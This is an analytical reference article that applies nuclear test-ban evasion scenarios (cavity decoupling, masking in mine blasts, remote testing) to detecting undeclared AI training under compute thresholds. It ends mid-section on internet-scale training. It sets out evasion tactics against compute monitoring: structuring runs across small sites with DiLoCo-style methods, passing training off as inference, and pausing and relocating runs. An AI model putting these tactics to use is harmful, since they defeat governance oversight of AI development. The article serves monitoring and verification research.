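# Nuclear test-ban evasion scenarios applied to the detection of undeclared AI training

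## Test-ban monitoring and the problem of undeclared AI training

Undeclared AI training is the training of an AI model without reporting it, when a law or agreement requires a report or forbids the training. An evader hides the violation, and a monitor tries to detect it. Nuclear test bans raised the same problem about seventy years ago. A state that gave up testing wanted to know how it would catch a rival that kept testing in secret, so government scientists worked out what the rival might try. It could muffle the explosion, hide the signal among those from ordinary blasting, or test where there were few sensors and it would be hard to tell who was responsible. Each scheme has a rough counterpart in AI training. Some of the monitors' answers may also work for AI, but others depend on the physics of explosions.

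### The test ban and its sensors

American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a complete ban in the mid-1950s and failed over verification. Underground explosions were harder to detect than explosions in the open air. Western governments therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government regarded such inspections as espionage. In 1963 the three settled for a partial ban that left underground testing legal. Washington and Moscow added a limit on underground tests in 1974, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, with a maximum yield of 150 kilotons. (Yield is the energy of an explosion, given in tons or kilotons of TNT.)

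The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, has no such threshold. Article I, in the text published by the Department of Justice Canada, forbids each party to carry out any nuclear explosion, including a civilian one, and requires it to prevent others from doing so anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, and only 35 have, according to a conference declaration on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications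 as of September 2026. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued, among other things, that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected.

Most states nonetheless behave as if the ban applied. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in 2017. But Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. The United States had not resumed testing by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

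The monitoring network did not wait for the treaty. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the organization it is to become, already runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a global network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors. The design in the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* has 321 stations of four types:

- 170 seismic stations, which measure shock waves in the ground;
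- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the oceans;
- 60 infrasound stations, which pick up atmospheric sound too low for human ears;
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, with 16 laboratories to help identify them.

By the end of 2025, engineers had installed and certified 293 of the stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and its equipment has tamper detectors. The network picked up all six North Korean tests.

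Seismic, ocean and air waves cross borders, so a monitor can detect many explosions without the testing state's cooperation or access to its territory. But inspectors can visit a suspect site under the treaty only once the treaty is in force.

### What a training run consists of

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. In each step, computer chips take a batch of text split into small fragments (tokens), predict each next token, and calculate how every parameter should change to improve the predictions. A large model needs thousands of chips, which divide this work. They have to pool their results before the next step can begin, so in ordinary training they exchange a great deal of data every few seconds. Developers therefore usually pack the chips close together and join them with very fast links. The chips run day and night for weeks or months,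 and nearly all the electricity they draw becomes heat.

Lawmakers and treaty drafters measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. There are two ways to arrive at the total. The first starts from the model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out the corrections. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts the ones in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so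 the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule fits pre-training on a fixed body of text, the first and usually largest phase, but it fits later phases less well. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces many answers and learns from the good ones, so part of the training is inference (running a model to produce outputs).

The second way starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

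Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% utilization would take about 29 days. Each H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the cluster performs 10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18, FLOP per second and finishes in about 2.5 million seconds.

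The second formula is more useful to a monitor. N and D are in the developer's own records, but a monitor who knows only how many chips a site holds, and for how long, can calculate an upper limit on the compute without access to the model. The formula also shows that an evader can use fewer chips by running them for longer. A tenth of the chips would take ten times as long to do the same run, so 1,000 H100s would need about 292 days.

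### The limits an evader would be evading

Two laws now impose duties on AI developers based on the compute used to train their models. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the model's risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must publish safety information when they release a model and report serious safety incidents to the state, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither law forbids a training run of any size. Both rely on developers to count their own compute, so the most likely evader is a company that understates its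 total.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter scheme, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, want to halt progress toward AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require an advance report that includes the code and data, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would be allowed without a report or approval.

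The draft also regulates chips and measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the power of one H100. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have to register all such sets within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip.

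The two kinds of limit support each other, as the arithmetic shows. The times in this table assume 40% utilization.

| Training compute | What applies above it | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report and approval, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban, in the same draft | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, EU AI Act | 29 days | 50 years |
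| 10^26 FLOP | Safety publication and incident reports, California SB 53 | 292 days | 500 years |

An owner who stays within the 16-chip allowance would need five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 10^22 run would take about a week on 16 chips running at full speed throughout. The obvious way around this limit is to have many small groups of chips work on one model. The draft partly covers this method, although violations would be hard to detect. It treats chips as a single set if they share a location, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task over a network.

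Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses, and the numbers would go out of date anyway as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP. They propose restrictions on research partly for this reason. Test-ban monitors never faced a similar problem, because a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1996 as in 1963.

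No international limit on training compute appears to be in force as of December 2026, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. A state that hides a large training run therefore breaks no treaty on compute, and the question of how to catch it concerns agreements that governments might make later.

### Where the comparison comes from, and where it strains

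*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how governments verified nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet and later American-Russian limits on weapons, and test bans. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be reduced to a level already managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete verification system that governments could tighten once they had the political will. AI security was a fairly low priority for states in 2023, and Baker thought they would probably accept less costly verification for it than they had for nuclear weapons, though that might change as the risks became more pressing.

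Baker's lessons for AI centre on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of a chip's activity that shows any tampering, and on inspections to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. This is closer to how inspectors account for uranium and plutonium than to seismology. Scher and colleagues draw directly on test bans, citing the 150-kiloton cap of 1974 as a precedent for writing a numerical limit into a treaty.

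The closer pairing in the next table, of three ways to hide a test with three ways to hide training, is this reference's own.

| What the evader does | Nuclear test | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the signal | Decoupling: explodes the device in a large underground cavity, so that weaker seismic waves enter the rock | Splits one run across many small sites |
| Hides it in permitted activity | Masking: fires the device together with a large legitimate blast, such as one at a mine | Passes the run off as cloud work or inference |
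| Moves it where it is hard to see or attribute | Tests where sensors are sparse or where nobody can prove who was responsible | Places the run where its power use and heat are hard to see |

The comparison is weakest on what counts as a violation. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so a monitor only has to show that one took place. All the compute limits above permit training below a threshold, so the monitor has to establish how much training took place. In that respect they resemble the 1974 threshold treaty, under which the parties had to estimate the size of known explosions. The range of permitted activity is also vast, since it includes nearly everything commercial data centers do.

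The more basic difference is how quickly the energy is released. At their rated 700 watts each, the 10,000 chips in the worked example draw 7 megawatts, not counting other equipment and cooling. Over 29 days they use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy of a 4-kiloton explosion. A bomb releases that energy in about a millionth of a second, and part of it travels through the rock to seismometers in other countries. A data center releases it over a month as warm air or water, without a jolt that a distant station could register, and many lawful data centers elsewhere do the same.

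A nuclear test is over before anyone can react to it, so test-ban monitors look for evidence that one has already happened. A training run can be discovered while it is still under way, and a monitor who finds a 29-day run on the tenth day can still stop it. The slow pace also helps the evader. Developers routinely save a model's state during training, so an evader can pause a run when suspicion rises and resume it later, perhaps somewhere else.

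## Three ways to hide a nuclear test, and how monitors answered them

An evader can spend years preparing for a nuclear test that lasts an instant. Two committees of the US National Academies reviewed the possible preparations in detail, in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) and *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Both judged that only two ways of concealing an explosion deserved serious attention: decoupling and masking by mine blasts. An evader who tests at sea hopes instead that nobody will be able to prove who did it.

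### Decoupling: muffling the explosion

Test engineers normally pack rock tightly around a device. Much of the energy melts, crushes and shifts that rock, sending out strong seismic waves. An evader can decouple the test by placing the device in a large cavity deep underground, where most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside. If the cavity is big enough, the wall springs back without breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Seismologists express the effect as a decoupling factor, the true yield divided by the yield they would estimate from the signal if they assumed there was no cavity.

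American negotiators brought the idea to the test-ban talks in 1959. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a US official accused China in February 2026 of having used it to hide a test in June 2020. China denies the charge.

The usual guide to the size of the cavity is the Latter criterion, which bears the name of the physicist Albert Latter:

p ≤ ½ρgh

Here p is the gas pressure on the cavity wall, ρ the average density of the rock, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. The criterion limits the gas pressure to half of ρgh, which is the pressure from the weight of the overlying rock. Most rock withstands squeezing much better than stretching, and the criterion keeps the surrounding rock squeezed during and just after the explosion so that it doesn't crack and let gas escape. At a depth of 1,000 meters in salt with a density of 2.2 tons per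 cubic meter, the limit is about 106 times atmospheric pressure.

At a fixed depth, the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield. For 1 kiloton in salt about a kilometer down, the National Research Council puts the necessary radius at 25 meters, which means removing 65,000 cubic meters of salt. Ten kilotons would need a radius of 54 meters. Enlarging the cavity beyond the size needed for full decoupling does not weaken the signal further.

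Only two decoupled nuclear explosions have yielded good measurements. Both took place in salt, in cavities that much larger explosions had already made.

| | Sterling (United States) | Azgir (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Year and place | 1966, Mississippi | 1976, in what is now Kazakhstan |
| Yield | 0.38 kilotons | 8 to 10 kilotons |
| Radius of the cavity | 17 meters | 37 meters |
| Explosion that made the cavity | 5.3 kilotons | 64 kilotons |
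| Decoupling factor from computer models | About 125 (before the test) | 50 to 65 (long after the test) |
| Decoupling factor measured | About 72 | 12 to 15 |

The Azgir factor comes from comparing two explosions. The 64-kiloton explosion that made the cavity in 1971 had a seismic magnitude of 6.06, and the 1976 test inside it had a magnitude of 4.06. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in ground motion, so the second signal was 100 times smaller. It looked like an ordinary 0.64-kiloton explosion, though the device had yielded 8 to 10 kilotons. Stations as far as Canada recorded the 1976 test, and news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

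The result was poor mainly because the cavity was too small. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that it could fully decouple about 3 kilotons, and the device yielded roughly three times that. The criterion for full decoupling leaves some margin, since Sterling exceeded it by a factor of 1.8 and still decoupled almost fully. But the two tests together suggest that the decoupling factor in salt drops sharply once the gas pressure exceeds the pressure from the overlying rock, which is only slightly higher than the gas pressure in Sterling.

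The factor of 70 therefore comes from a single explosion of less than half a kiloton. People have still applied it to much larger yields, claiming for example that a 70-kiloton test could pass for 1 kiloton and escape detection. The National Research Council called this claim false on both counts. Nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton test, because that would take a stable cavity about 200 meters across, and the IMS would confidently detect a 1-kiloton signal anyway.

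Even much smaller cavities are hard to obtain. Salt flows slowly under pressure, so air-filled cavities are generally unstable below about 900 to 1,300 meters, while a shallow cavity may not contain the blast. In the 1980s Soviet engineers set off fifteen nuclear explosions in salt near Astrakhan to make storage space for gas products, and most or all of the cavities closed within several years. Only eight surviving explosion-made cavities in the former Soviet Union could fully decouple a test of a kiloton or more. All are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, out of Russia's reach, and monitors know where they are.

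An evader could instead dissolve a new cavity in salt by pumping in fresh water and pumping out brine. The industry's rule of thumb is seven volumes of water for each volume of salt, so a cavity for a 1-kiloton explosion would take about 460,000 cubic meters of water. The evader would have to dispose of the brine without anyone noticing, then empty the cavity, because an explosion in brine would couple well to the surrounding salt. No country is known to have tested a nuclear device in a cavity made this way.

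North Korea has no known salt deposits, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites lack thick ones, so a tester there would have to dig in hard rock. That costs more and leaves a pile of rubble to hide. Radioactive gas can also leak through cracks in the rock. Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock, but small chemical explosions have given decoupling factors of about 20 to 40. The council thought a cautious evader would plan on a factor of only 10 to 20 and stay below half a kiloton.

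### What is left of the signal

To see how much decoupling helps at 1 kiloton, one can convert the yield into a magnitude. For small explosions in geologically stable regions, the National Research Council uses the formula

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A coupled 1-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Decoupled by a factor of 70, it looks like an explosion of 1/70 kiloton, or 14 tons, and its magnitude is 4.45 − 1.85 = 2.6. In tectonically active regions, where the rock absorbs more of the waves, the constant is about 4.05 and the decoupled test comes out at 2.2.

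The change also places the test among many more seismic events. The council counts about 21 events a day worldwide above magnitude 4, and ten times as many for each unit the threshold drops. By that rule, seven or eight events a day reach magnitude 4.45, while more than 500 reach 2.6.

Monitors can counter decoupling by using higher-frequency waves, because the factor of 70 holds only at low frequencies. An explosion produces vibrations of roughly equal strength up to a "corner frequency" and weaker ones above it. Larger sources have lower corner frequencies. A coupled explosion breaks up a wide zone of rock, all of which acts as the source, whereas the source of a decoupled explosion is closer to the size of its cavity. In one calculation for 10 kilotons, the corner frequency was 2 hertz (vibrations per second) for the coupled explosion and 12.5 hertz for the decoupled one. Between those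 frequencies, the coupled signal weakens as frequency rises while the decoupled signal stays roughly constant, so the gap between them narrows. The decoupling factor drops from 70 to about 15 at 10 hertz. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the drop occurs at higher frequencies, with the factor falling to 30 at about 15 hertz and 10 at about 25 hertz.

High-frequency vibrations die out over long distances, so they are of little use to faraway stations. Regional stations, within about 1,600 kilometers, often record vibrations of up to 20 hertz where the crust carries them well, as it does in most of Russia, all of North Korea and the areas near the Chinese and Indian test sites. Seismologists have used such stations to detect chemical explosions of only one or two tons about 300 kilometers away, in northeast China.

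Soviet archives also show how much regional stations can add. Western seismologists had monitored the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan from afar for decades. When regional recordings became available after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 more nuclear explosions there, most of them below a kiloton.

How low a yield a network can detect depends on how sure of detection one wants to be. Monitors usually quote the yield that a network would detect nine times out of ten. An evader who fears exposure cares about the yield that it would detect only one time in ten, which is roughly a third as large. The National Research Council estimated both, using the networks of 2010:

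| Stations and region | Chance of detection | Coupled test | Decoupled in salt (factor 70) | Decoupled in hard rock (factor 20 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 10% | 6 tons | 0.4 kt | 0.1–0.2 kt |
| Regional stations | 90% | 20 tons | 1.6 kt | 0.4–0.9 kt |
| Distant stations; Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 10% | 40 tons | 2.5 kt | 0.7–1.4 kt |
| Distant stations; same regions | 90% | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.7–3.6 kt |
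| Distant stations; rest of the world | 10% | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.8–3.6 kt |
| Distant stations; rest of the world | 90% | 200 tons | 16 kt | 4–9 kt |

The larger figures in the salt column assume a decoupling factor of 70 at yields where nobody has achieved it, and the council warned against treating them as practical limits. It concluded that in most of the northern hemisphere, an evader would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection to 10%.

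The CTBTO is more cautious. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in February 2026 that the IMS can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, according to Liang. Liang adds that seismic networks can detect much smaller tests at places of special concern, such as former test sites, where recordings of past explosions help analysts recognize a new one.

An evader who has to test repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each test has a 90% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all of them escape is 81% for two tests and 73% for three.

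### Masking: hiding the test among mine blasts

According to a 1992 estimate, mining companies in the United States set off about 30 blasts a day that exceed 50 tons of explosive, several a month that reach a kiloton, and a few that exceed ten kilotons. In the early 1990s, some experts worried that such blasts would overwhelm the monitors. An evader might also set off a nuclear device at the same moment as a large mining blast, so that monitors would attribute the whole signal to mining.

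The way miners use explosives makes it hard to hide a nuclear test in a mine blast. Miners want to break rock into pieces of a convenient size without damaging the mine, so they divide the charge into many small units, typically of less than 100 kilograms, and fire them one after another. This practice, called ripple firing, can spread a large blast over tens of seconds. At any instant, the seismic waves are only about as strong as those from one unit. A survey of the former Soviet Union found that ripple firing typically cuts the seismic signal by a factor of 30 to 100 compared with a single charge of the same total size. A nuclear device releases all its energy at once, so its signal stands out from the longer, weaker signal of the mine blast unless the device is very small.

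In a 1993 study, Smith combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions to see how large a shot could be hidden in a mine blast. He concluded that, to stay hidden, the shot should not exceed 10% of the total explosive. Both National Academies committees adopted this rule, but the yields derived from it differ.

In the body of its appendix on evasion, the National Research Council equates the largest routine mine blasts in the 2007–2008 records, of about magnitude 3.9, with a single nuclear explosion of around 200 tons in a stable region or 600 tons in a tectonically active one. (The formulas it cites give about 280 and 710 tons.) Ten percent of the council's figures is 20 to 60 tons. The council gives the limit as "a few hundred tons of nuclear yield or less" in the appendix's summary and as 10 to 50 tons in the report's main text.

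The council does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that "10%" can refer to two different quantities. Miners may load several kilotons of explosive, and a tenth of that is a few hundred tons. The blast's weak signal would suggest a much smaller yield, a tenth of which is a few dozen tons. Only the smaller range has a derivation behind it. Under either range, an evader trying to hide a full kiloton would also have to decouple it, with the difficulties that involves, and the mine would serve mainly as an excuse for the digging.

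Regular blasting also helps the monitor because each blast adds to an archive of recordings from the same place. Analysts can compare new signals with the archive to spot any that do not fit. The National Research Council found only six mining regions in the world whose routine blasts produced signals above magnitude 3.5, among them the coalfields of Wyoming and parts of Siberia. These regions stood out on a map of seismic events because nearly all the events there happened in daylight, whereas earthquakes happen at all hours.

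Depth is another problem for the evader. A nuclear test has to be deep to contain its radioactivity, but the biggest mining charges go off in surface mines, and blasts in deep mines rarely exceed 10 tons because larger ones would damage the tunnels. The evader would therefore have to combine a large surface blast with a deep nuclear test nearby, an operation that could involve thousands of people. Surface blasts also make low-frequency sound in the air, and deep explosions do not, so analysts can compare the sound with the seismic signal to estimate how much of the energy came from below.

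The treaty's weakness here is that states report chemical explosions of 300 tons or more only voluntarily. A government accused of testing could say that the suspicious signal came from a large single charge of ordinary explosive, and the National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that this would be difficult to check. Such charges are rare, however, and one would attract attention by itself. The academy suggested installing seismometers near the mines of concern and helping mine operators adopt modern ripple firing, which saves them money and makes their blasts quieter.

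Both committees were more dismissive of hiding a test behind an earthquake. The evader would have to wait months or years with a device in the ground, then fire it within minutes of a suitable earthquake, and analysts could probably still separate the two signals. *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (Carmichael, 2025) tested part of that conclusion. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, added recordings of a 1.7-ton buried blast to earthquake signals and searched them with a detector that looks for signals resembling a known explosion. The detection rate was 97% in ordinary background noise and 37% among earthquake signals.

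This matters most for very small explosions in places with frequent seismic activity, because an evader would not need to wait for one particular earthquake. The result concerns one kind of detector and a blast hundreds of times smaller than a kiloton, so it does not change the committees' estimates for larger tests.

### Remote sites: leaving nobody to blame

An underground test leaves evidence in the country where it took place, such as a shaft or a radioactive chamber, so a monitor who locates the explosion usually knows whom to accuse. Testing in a thinly monitored region on land makes detection less likely, as the lower rows of the detection table show, but the evidence stays in the ground. Satellite photographs may also reveal the site before the test. In 1977 the Soviet government alerted Washington to what looked like South African preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert. US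 intelligence had missed them, and the pressure that followed stopped the work.

Explosions at sea, by contrast, are easy to detect because sound travels through the deep ocean for thousands of kilometers. Hydroacoustic stations can pick up explosions of a few kilograms in most deep waters. Water also passes energy into the seabed very efficiently. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in 2000, an explosion of a few tons on board registered at magnitude 3.5. An explosion in hard rock would have needed about 100 tons to reach the same magnitude. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that the IMS can reliably identify underwater explosions of 1 ton or less as explosions, though proving that one was nuclear might require debris samples.

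Monitors detect a test in the air mainly with infrasound stations, radionuclide samplers, and satellites that watch for the flash and radiation. The satellites belong to individual states, not to the IMS. The academy put the IMS's threshold for identifying an atmospheric explosion as nuclear at about 500 tons over northern continents and 1 kiloton worldwide. Radionuclide samples give the strongest proof, but they take days to arrive and do little to locate the explosion.

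None of these sensors can establish who owned the ship or aircraft that carried the device. To narrow the list of suspects, investigators would have to track vessels and planes, intercept communications, and analyze debris for clues to the design. A state might even test on another country's territory, and then the physical evidence would point to the host. The academy judged that an evader could not know in advance what foreign intelligence services would see or overhear. This uncertainty gives an evader reason to hesitate, but it does not guarantee that investigators could identify the state responsible for a test.

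In the best-known case, an American Vela satellite registered signals in 1979 that suggested a nuclear test over the South Atlantic or the southwest Indian Ocean. Experts have disagreed ever since about whether there was a test, partly because of the limits of the instruments. A 1994 review concluded that there was no test. The academy wrote in 2002 that newer instruments would settle such a case.

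### Clearing every obstacle at once

An evader has to escape every method of detection at once, so the largest test that could be hidden can't be calculated from seismic limits alone. The IMS can detect a coupled test of about 100 tons across most of the northern hemisphere, and multiplying that by a decoupling factor of 70 gives a limit of 7 kilotons. A National Academy of Sciences committee did this calculation in 2002 and rejected the result as implausible because it accounted only for seismic detection. The committee instead drew up ten questions about decoupling, all of which an evader would have to answer satisfactorily for the same test. The main ones fall under four headings.

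- **Excavation.** Does the country have suitable rock in a remote area that it controls? Can it dig a large enough cavity, keep it from collapsing, and hide the material it removes?
- **Containment.** Can it keep in all the radioactive gas? Decoupling weakens the seismic waves, but the amount of radioactive material still matches the full yield. Russian accounts indicate that every underground test at Novaya Zemlya, and about half of those at Semipalatinsk, released some.
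- **Secrecy.** Can it silence everyone who digs, builds, measures or learns the results, and do so again for each further test?
- **Yield control.** Can its designers be sure that the device will not explode with more force than planned? If it does, the cavity will be too small, and the test may turn out like Azgir.

An evader has to succeed on every one of these points. If it had an independent 90% chance of clearing each of ten obstacles, it would clear all ten only 35% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the academy did not attach probabilities to its questions and some of the obstacles are linked. A state with long testing experience would also do better than a newcomer on several of them at once. The committee judged that an evader could not confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. Ten years later, the National Research Council extended the list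 and lowered the limit to about 1 kiloton for well-monitored continents, mainly because regional seismology had improved.

Some specialists think that larger decoupled tests are feasible. Turnbull and Leith proposed that a state could use large mined cavities for yields well above 1 kiloton. Stevens and colleagues argued in 1991 that even an undersized cavity in salt could give very large decoupling factors, which would let an evader hide a test with much less digging. The council answered Stevens and colleagues with measurements from Azgir, which showed far less decoupling than their calculations imply. Its answer to Turnbull and Leith is less direct, because nobody has tested a nuclear device in a mined cavity of that size. The council cites the cost, the risks of collapse and leaks, and the likelihood that someone would notice the work.

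Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had already tested evasively in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The council replied that seismometers had recorded both explosions. This reply is convincing for the 1972 explosion, which 47 stations recorded at magnitude 4.6. It is weaker for the 1979 explosion, of about 0.3 kilotons, because the seismic analysis that the council cites appeared in 1993, the year after *The New York Times* reported the explosion. An archived recording is of limited use to a monitor who does not know to look for it, although the council notes that later stations would have recorded the explosion much better.

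### What a hidden test would be worth

A monitor can tolerate some undetected tests if they would teach the evader little. The National Academy of Sciences therefore asked what a state could learn at each yield, and whether it could hide the test. The answers depend heavily on how much the state has already tested. In the table, a boosted weapon uses a small amount of fusion fuel to make its fission explosion more efficient. A safety test checks that accidentally detonating the ordinary explosive in a bomb would not produce a significant nuclear yield.

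| Yield | Can the evader hide it? | Value to a state with little experience | Value to an experienced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 tons | Probably | Safety tests | Safety tests; checking designs of up to about 100 tons |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kt | In some circumstances | Somewhat lighter and more efficient simple fission weapons | Part of the development of a thermonuclear weapon's first stage |
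| 1–2 kt to 20 kt | Unlikely | Low-yield boosted weapons; eventually some thermonuclear ones | The same, with less difficulty |
| Above 20 kt | No | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of both |

Russia and China are best placed to hide a small test and, because of their experience, would learn the most from it, but the academy judged that the results would add little to the threat their tested weapons already pose to the United States. A newcomer is less able to conceal a test and would learn less from the very small ones it might manage to hide. Such a state would gain the most from developing boosted and thermonuclear weapons, which require repeated tests well above a kiloton. A simple fission bomb may not need a test, and the United States dropped an untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945. The academy concluded that hidden tests below its limit would reduce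 the treaty's benefit to the United States very little.

Opponents of the treaty dispute this as well as the seismology. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* summarizes their view that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. The academy's argument also covers only the danger to the United States, and small improvements in a neighbor's weapons may matter much more to other countries.

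It also depends on the assumption that a useful program takes many tests, each of which risks exposure. Both committees allowed for exceptions. A state that had obtained a proven design from someone else might need only one test to confirm that it had built the weapon correctly, and the National Research Council thought such a state might accept the risk of being caught once.

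## Splitting a training run across many small sites

A nuclear tester who wants a weaker signal has to muffle an explosion that happens in one place, but an AI developer can divide a training run among many sites, each within the 16-H100 allowance of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Financial investigators call this kind of scheme structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold. The draft prohibits this, but a monitor who found one such site, or node, would still have to show that it was working with others.

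### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to share out a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and every training step has three parts:

1. Each replica processes its own share of the text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs.
2. The replicas send each other their gradients and average them.
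3. Every replica applies the same averaged change, so all copies are identical when the next step begins.

Exchanging gradients is the difficult part, because a gradient has one number for every parameter and is therefore as big as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines the case of training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. One exchange at 32 bits per number would take about eight days. At that rate, the run's roughly 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

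Data centers solve this with fast links between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that links between chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between servers carry tens. Large models also need these links because no single chip can hold the whole model. Developers therefore also divide its layers, or the calculations within a layer, among many chips, which must exchange intermediate results, called activations, for every batch of text.

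Ordinary training also proceeds in lockstep, so one slow or broken machine holds up all the others. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though its 16,384 H100s were in a purpose-built cluster.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training lets separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging updates only occasionally. The basic version, local SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure described above. Each group trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the groups average their parameters, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H.

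DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, changes what happens at the exchange. In the notation of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), slightly simplified, the replicas first compute

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where M is the number of replicas, θ_old the parameters they all shared at the last exchange, and θ_m the parameters that replica m has reached since. Δ is thus the average distance the replicas have moved. A second, "outer" optimizer treats it as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every replica then continues from the new shared model. The DiLoCo researchers found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI.

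The drawback is that the replicas diverge. Two replicas may improve in different ways that do not combine well, so their average can be worse than either. The problem grows with the number of replicas.

Later methods reduce the traffic further. Developers can use fewer bits for each number, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in fragments at staggered times while the chips keep computing. With 4-bit numbers, it needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

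Decoupled DiLoCo, which a Google team published in April 2026, also lets each replica work at its own pace instead of in lockstep. A coordinating program merges whatever fragments have arrived, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more text. With eight replicas, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Replicas could fail and rejoin, and the team mixed two generations of chips in one run. An evader could therefore use whatever chips were available and continue training after losing a node.

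All these methods require every node to hold a complete copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each node instead holds a few layers and passes its activations to the next. That allows much larger models, but the nodes have to communicate constantly. Avraham and colleagues made it workable over the internet by shrinking the activations about a hundredfold.

### Runs over the public internet

Several groups have openly trained models this way, mostly to pool computing power from many owners. The compute figures in this table come from the formula 6ND.

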